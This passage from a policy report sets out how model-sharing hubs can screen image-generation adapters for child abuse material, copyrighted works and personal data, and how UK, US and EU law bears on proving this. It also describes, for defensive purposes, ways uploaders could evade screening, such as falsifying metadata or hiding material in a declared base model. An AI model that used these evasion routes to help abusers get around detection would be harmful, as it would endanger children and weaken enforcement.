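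Reading the metadata takes almost as little work. A hub can identify careless uploaders from a filename or a list of caption words, and Transformer's investigation suggests there are plenty of them. The check misses anyone who deletes or falsifies the text, and broad search terms flag far too many innocent files. For example, much of Civitai is devoted to anime characters, and Wagner and Cetinic found the tag "girls" on 15.7% of its models, or about 36,000. A hub should use metadata to find suspicious uploads, but should never clear an upload because its metadata looks innocent.

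Next the hub should check which base model the upload was made from, because each detector works only for the base model it was built for. For a full-sized upload, the hub can compare the weights with those of the declared parent, which takes some storage and computing time. An adapter's matrix sizes show which family of base models it was made for, but not which member of that family. For example, an adapter made for Pony or Illustrious, two popular offshoots of SDXL, would have the same matrix sizes as one made for SDXL itself.

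This check also has to go back more than one step in a model's lineage. Someone could train a full-sized model on the forbidden material, declare it as the base, and share a harmless adapter for it. The adapter would pass every test, and the hub would find the material only by comparing the declared base with a model it already trusted.

Weight-space screening comes fourth and still takes little enough compute to run on every upload. But the AISI detector for Stable Diffusion 1.5 examines only the layers through which the prompt affects the picture. In AISI's survey, about a fifth of the adapters with information on which layers they changed had changed only other kinds of layer, so a detector limited to attention layers would probably have nothing to examine in them. About half of the detailed training records also mentioned training the text encoder, which the method doesn't examine.

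Adapters for a new base model also go unscreened until somebody builds a detector for that model. Making 300 harmless adapters to train the detector would take one graphics card about 75 hours, at 15 minutes each. Collecting enough real CSAM adapters to test it would take longer, and only an authorised body could do that.

Activation probing takes much more computing, so the hub should keep it for suspicious adapters. Probing one adapter with 512 noise samples takes roughly as much computing as generating 512 pictures. Probing the 1,099 adapters flagged in the example above would take as much as generating about 560,000 pictures, compared with 51 million for all 100,000 uploads. Using only four samples, as in the FLUX.1-dev test, would reduce the computing enough for much wider use but might produce more false flags. The hub would also have to get the CSAM version of the classifier from the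 researchers or an authorised body.

While a flagged adapter awaits review, the hub could delay its publication or hide it from search. Either measure would annoy an innocent artist, but the hub can reverse it. The hub shouldn't publicly accuse anyone or close an account based on a flag that is wrong ten times out of eleven.

The hub would refer the remaining suspected CSAM adapters to an authorised body. This is the most expensive check because it takes specialists' time, and few organisations are allowed to do it. A referral should include the earlier results and the uploader's other files so that the specialists can start with the strongest cases. Where the law lets them run the model, they can test whether it produces illegal images. If it does, that may be enough to justify removing it.

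This sequence helps little with copyrighted works or private records, which a hub can test for only if a complainant supplies the material. The hub has one advantage over an outside auditor because it holds many other adapters for the same base model. If a photographer complains about an adapter, the hub can check how often other people's adapters score as high on her pictures. Adapters for the same kind of subject would make the best comparison, though some of their makers may have used her pictures too.

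### Hubs that train adapters for their users

Some services train adapters on pictures that users upload. These services can examine the training data directly, which removes much of the uncertainty described in the earlier sections. They can compare the pictures with lists of known abuse images, ask for proof of consent when the pictures show a real person, and refuse to start training. A match with one of these lists also identifies a particular file, which a weight-space flag cannot do.

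Metaphysic, a company that makes AI video for film studios, comes close to this arrangement. It told Thorn that its contracts require studios to guarantee that their material is legal and that the people shown have consented. Human moderators then look at every item, and software separates sexual content from pictures of children so that no model trains on both. Portnoff reports that the company had checked all its datasets and found no CSAM. Civitai told Thorn that it had no datasets to check, because it hosts models that other people develop.

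Screening would be harder for a public service than for one that serves film studios, which are unusually well-behaved customers. Metaphysic says its detector for sexual content is about 95% accurate and that its age estimates are generally less accurate. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of innocent pictures, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one picture in 64% of innocent 20-picture datasets. A public service would therefore also need human reviewers, who could settle most of these cases by looking at the flagged picture.

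Lists of known images also miss new ones, including newly generated CSAM. An uploader might submit only legal pictures of a child, then privately combine the finished adapter with a pornographic one. Scanning therefore cannot show that an adapter is safe, even if all its training pictures were legal.

A training service could also keep a signed record linking each finished adapter to the pictures the service scanned. If the file hadn't changed, other hubs could accept the adapter with fewer checks and concentrate on adapters without a record. A missing record wouldn't be suspicious in itself, because many hobbyists train at home for convenience or privacy. Offenders can do the same, so scanning before training would probably lead most of them to train on their own computers, leaving hubs with the harder job of examining the finished files.

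## Legal cases and what regulators can verify

A hub can remove an adapter because it looks suspicious, but a prosecutor, regulator or claimant has to prove what the relevant law requires, which is often something other than the contents of the training data.

| Area of law | What somebody must prove | Who must prove it | Could the weights alone prove it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK offence on CSAM generators | Somebody made or adapted the file to create CSAM | Prosecutor | No, but they can support other evidence of its purpose |
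| UK offence on fake intimate images | A reasonable person would think the file was for making them | Prosecutor | Rarely, because the name and description matter too |
| EU data protection | A model trained on personal data is anonymous | The developer who relies on this | No, but extracting a record can disprove it |
| EU AI Act | A public summary describes the training content | The model's provider | No, but a test may expose an omission |
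| Copyright | Somebody copied the work, in training or in the model | Copyright owner | Sometimes, if the model recites a long passage |
| Terms of service | The uploader accepted the terms and broke them | The company | No |

### AI models made to create abuse imagery

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in the UK to make or adapt a "thing" for creating, or helping to create, child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a LoRA adapter would count even though it can't produce a picture without its base model. In late August 2026, the official text still listed the offence as not in force.

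Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the uploader trained on. The government's factsheet on the Act describes offenders who train models on large amounts of abuse imagery or on the likeness of a specific child. An offender could train an adapter on a child's likeness using ordinary school photographs. A perfect test for abuse images in the training data would find nothing in that adapter, but it would still be illegal if its maker adapted it to create CSAM. The offence depends on the adapter's purpose, so a parent who trained one on similar photographs to make a birthday card would not be committing it.

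The prosecutor has to prove the purpose, and a filename, forum post or price list is probably better evidence of it than the weights. The factsheet mentions an anonymous web page with links to optimised models of 128 named victims of sexual abuse. An investigator who got an adapter from that page would have strong evidence of its purpose before running any test.

A classifier's flag is also much more likely to be correct in such a case. Suppose the other evidence already makes it 50% likely that an adapter is a CSAM adapter. If the classifier flags every CSAM adapter and 4.21% of the others, a flag raises the probability to 96%. Among ordinary uploads, where perhaps one in a thousand is a CSAM adapter, a flag would be correct only 2% of the time. The 96% figure assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the other evidence.

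Someone accused of possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they can prove they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. This could protect a person who downloaded a file called "Test model", but it isn't available to whoever made the file. A warning that a classifier had flagged the file would make the defence harder to use.

Under a separate exemption, a hub that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know at the time that the file was a CSAM generator and promptly removed it on finding out. Suspicion alone doesn't remove this protection. A flag that is wrong ten times out of eleven hardly amounts to knowledge, though confirmation from an authorised tester presumably would. The exemption doesn't require hubs to look for these files, and by itself gives them little reason to do so. The Online Safety Act 2023 places separate duties about illegal content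 on the services it regulates.

The new offence also has a defence for people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, which should help a hub employee who keeps a flagged adapter long enough to examine its weights. The defence applies only to the generator offence, so it doesn't settle whether the employee may create a picture with the adapter.

If the police identify the uploader, they may find much better evidence on the person's computer. The factsheet describes a scan used at the UK border that can check a device in about 15 seconds for files in the police's Child Abuse Image Database. The scan recognises only files already in the database, so it would miss an adapter trained on them. But a folder of training images would show which files the uploader had, and no test on an adapter can do that reliably.

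### Authorised testing in the UK

Testers have to run a suspected adapter to find out what it can produce. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a legal defence for testers it has authorised. This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but ministers have to make regulations and then approve particular testers before anyone is authorised. They can attach conditions, charge fees, withdraw an authorisation and make some breaches a criminal offence.

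The power covers testing whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and whether anyone could use it to do so. A general image model may be able to produce illegal images even if nobody built it for that purpose, so a tester should give the base model the same prompts as the adapter. If both produce similar illegal images, the output is weak evidence that the uploader adapted the model to create them.

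The power covers offences involving extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults as well as CSAM, so the government could authorise the same organisation to test for several kinds of abuse.

### US limits on testing

US law bans generating CSAM and has no comparable exception for researchers, so Suriyakumar and colleagues developed a test that produces no images.

A researcher who generated obscene AI images of children could still face a production charge in the US, despite a recent appeal ruling that may seem to loosen this restriction. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), the Seventh Circuit upheld a trial judge's dismissal of a charge of possessing such images at home. The court relied on an earlier Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and the government had conceded that the images didn't depict a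 real child. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor remained. The dismissed charge also concerned possession in a private home, which a hub's office is not.

The evidence in the case against Anderegg came from a report by Meta and a search, not from tests on model weights. Meta reported images that an Instagram user had sent to a minor, along with messages in which the user explained how he had made them with Stable Diffusion. Investigators then searched Anderegg's home and devices. The government alleges that he had added software components that let the model depict genitalia, but the charges concern the images, not those components.

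Training data could matter more in a future US case. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography, partly because nobody had abused a child to make it. In a separate opinion in the Anderegg case, Lee noted that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image models. If demand for AI-generated images increases demand for real abuse images to train on, the 2002 reasoning weakens. The Anderegg court didn't have enough evidence to decide whether it does.

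A prosecutor who made that argument about a particular adapter would have to show that its maker trained it on images of real abuse. A weight classifier can't show this, because some of the adapters it learned to recognise may have been trained on synthetic images or ordinary photographs.

The 2002 decision also distinguished wholly virtual images from altered photographs of real, identifiable children. Evidence that an adapter had learned a particular child's face might therefore help a US prosecutor more than evidence that it had learned a general category of image.

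### Tools for fake intimate images

The UK has a similar offence for tools that create fake intimate images of adults, in force since 29 June 2026. It covers making, adapting and supplying a tool but not possessing one, and the maximum sentence is three years. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on these offences.

The legal test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was made or supplied for this use. The accused has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it without the consent of the person shown.

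The same weights could therefore be legal in one upload and illegal in another. One user might train an adapter on an actress's publicity photographs and offer it for making film posters. Another might copy the file, describe it as a way to make nude images of her and recommend a pornographic base model. A classifier run on the weights would give both files the same score, and proof that the training pictures were innocent wouldn't clear the second uploader.

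### Personal data and anonymity

European data protection law applies to information about identifiable people. In the view of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The Board set out this position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, in response to the possible argument that the law doesn't apply to a model because it is only a set of numbers. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant chance that somebody's personal data could be extracted from it or obtained through queries, by any means people are reasonably likely to use.

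The Board suggests testing a developer's claim that a model is anonymous with membership inference, extraction and reconstruction attacks, among other tests. Regulators can also look at how the developer chose the data, trained the model and documented the work. The developer has to justify the claim, which is much easier for a complainant than having to prove what happened in training.

A patient who gets a model to recite her clinic letter has strong evidence that the model isn't anonymous, even if she can't show how the uploader got the letter. As with any recited text, she should also check whether the base model recites it too.

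Membership tests are harder to use as evidence of anonymity. A low average detection rate can hide a few people, such as patients with rare diseases, whose records are much easier to detect. A developer should report the results for the most exposed records as well as the average. When the test finds very little, as it did for GPT-2 with LoRA, the developer should also run stronger attacks before concluding that the model is safe.

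In June 2025, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, announced PANAME, a project to build a software library for testing the privacy of AI models. Shared software would make it easier for regulators to compare results, but they would still need the developer or a complainant to provide the records needed to set a threshold.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, includes the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but not a list of every work. A photographer could learn from a summary that a provider had scraped a certain website, but not whether the provider had used her picture.

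Most people who share fine-tunes don't have to publish one. Under Commission guidelines from the same month, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, their duties cover only the modification.

Training a typical adapter takes far less compute than this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, like the smallest Llama-2, that is about 8.4 × 10²² operations, so the one-third threshold is 2.8 × 10²². Fine-tuning the model for three epochs on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or around 1/170,000 of the threshold. LoRA needs somewhat fewer operations than this estimate.

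The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a provider. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model and request access to it, including to the source code. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the start of these powers. They could help the Office check a large developer's summary of its training data, since a dataset test might reveal a collection that the developer had left out. But a hobbyist's adapter would usually have no summary to check.

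### Whether a model contains a copyrighted work

Courts in Germany and England reached different conclusions in November 2025 about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. Both were first-instance rulings, which higher courts can overturn.

In GEMA v OpenAI, the music rights organisation GEMA showed a Munich court that OpenAI's chatbot could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. The court compared the output with lyrics in the training data and decided that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the model contained copies of the lyrics, even though the model stored them only as numerical parameters.

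This reasoning could help a publisher whose articles a fine-tune reproduces word for word, though the publisher would still need to run the base model as a control. It would help much less if the publisher's only evidence were a membership test, which can suggest that somebody trained on a text without showing that anyone could recover the text from the model.

In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because its weights didn't store or reproduce them, even though training on the photographs had changed those weights. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty won a limited trade mark claim over generated pictures that contained versions of its watermarks.

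Under the English ruling, a photographer could prove that an adapter learned from her pictures and still fail to show that the file was an infringing copy. She might instead sue over the copying during training, but she would need to know where it happened, and the weights don't record the uploader's country. The English and Munich rulings can partly be reconciled, because the Munich court had evidence that the model could recite text, while the London court considered a model that did not store the photographs. But a model can memorise some works and not others, so a court may need evidence about the particular work.

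### Inspecting training data in lawsuits

Claimants who sue an identified company can ask for its records instead of inferring the training data from its model. In US lawsuits that authors brought against OpenAI, the parties agreed in 2024 on a procedure that let the authors' representatives search the training data on a secured computer without internet access. Such a search can find an exact copy of a book even if the model never reproduces its text.

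Company records can also show where the data came from. In Bartz v Anthropic, the authors' case relied on evidence that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. The judge ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies for a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claim. A membership test couldn't have shown whether Anthropic bought a book or downloaded it illegally, because the weights don't record how the company got it.

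None of these outcomes depended on a membership test or a weight classifier. The claimants had a company to sue and could use its output or records as evidence. A photographer who objects to an adapter released anonymously may have no one to sue and no records to use.

### Training on another company's outputs

A company that accuses a rival of training on its model's answers has to connect those answers to an account and its terms of service. The best place to start is usually the company's own logs, which can show who paid for the account, what the customer asked and how many answers the company sent. If the customer used false names or many separate accounts, the company may also have to link them through payment details or IP addresses.

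Logs show that somebody collected the answers, but not that they trained a particular model on them. A watermark or a dataset test can help show that they did. Suppose a company finds an account that requested 100,000 answers to programming questions. It could compare how a suspect model responds to those answers and to similar ones that the company never sent. A positive result and the logs together would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

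Even conclusive proof that a fine-tune was trained on answers from a company's model wouldn't establish that the uploader breached a contract, if the uploader took the answers from a public dataset and never accepted the company's terms.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. A 2022 settlement with the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, required the company to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without parental permission.

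These cases concerned how the companies had collected and used personal data, so the regulator didn't need to reconstruct a training set from the weights. The European Data Protection Board also says regulators can order the deletion of an unlawfully developed model if lesser measures aren't enough.

Deletion is harder to enforce once a model is public. A hub can remove its copy, but people who downloaded the file can keep using it or upload it somewhere else.

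The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also provides for image deletion orders, which weren't in force in late August 2026. A court will be able to order people convicted of certain intimate-image offences to put the pictures beyond use. The definition of a picture includes data that can be converted into one. It is unclear whether an adapter counts as such data, and the Munich and London courts disagreed on a similar question.

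### Training records that others can check

A regulator could require a developer to keep records from the start. The simplest record is a signed manifest, which lists a hash for every training file. If the developer signs it before training, nobody can later replace a listed file without changing its hash. But the manifest can't show that the developer used every listed file, or that they used nothing else.

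Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a stronger check in 2023. The developer keeps a training transcript, which includes the data, its order, the settings and several saved versions of the model. A verifier reruns parts of the training and checks that each part leads from one saved version to the next. The researchers also proposed testing whether the model had temporarily memorised the data it had supposedly just been trained on, which could reveal files that the developer listed but didn't use.

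For a large model, the verifier may be able to rerun only a sample of the training. If one of a run's 100 parts is false and the verifier reruns ten at random, the chance of choosing the false one is 10%. Small adapters are much easier to check. If an adapter took 15 minutes to train, the verifier can rerun all of the training on similar hardware in about the same time.

The rerun has to match closely, or a developer could hide the effect of a few extra files within the permitted error. Different graphics cards round numbers differently, which makes an exact match difficult. To reduce this problem, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed in 2024 that the developer train at higher precision, round the results at agreed points and record the rounding choices so that a verifier with a different card can reproduce them.

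An exact match would show that the listed files and settings produce the finished model, which is far more than a membership test can establish. It wouldn't show that the developer had permission to use the files. The verifier could then compare the files with known abuse images, medical records or a publisher's archive. Private data would require a trusted verifier, since a hospital couldn't publish its patients' letters to prove what it had used.

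### Anonymous uploaders

These checks work only if somebody keeps the records and hands them over. A regulator can fine a company that refuses, but an anonymous hobbyist may live in another country, and may have used a false name and deleted the training folder. A court can order the hub to disclose any email or IP address it has for the hobbyist, but these may not identify the person.

The person who uploads a file may also not be the person who trained it. The users who copied thousands of adapters from Civitai to Hugging Face probably never had most of the training pictures, so they couldn't provide a transcript even if they wanted to.

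A hub that required a transcript for every new upload would have to reject many innocent adapters whose makers kept no records. It could instead approve uploads faster when they come with a transcript. This would give honest hobbyists a reason to keep their training files and let reviewers spend more time on uploads without a transcript. Someone who had trained on abuse images would be unlikely to submit them for inspection, so for those adapters the hub would still depend on the weights and the uploader's description.
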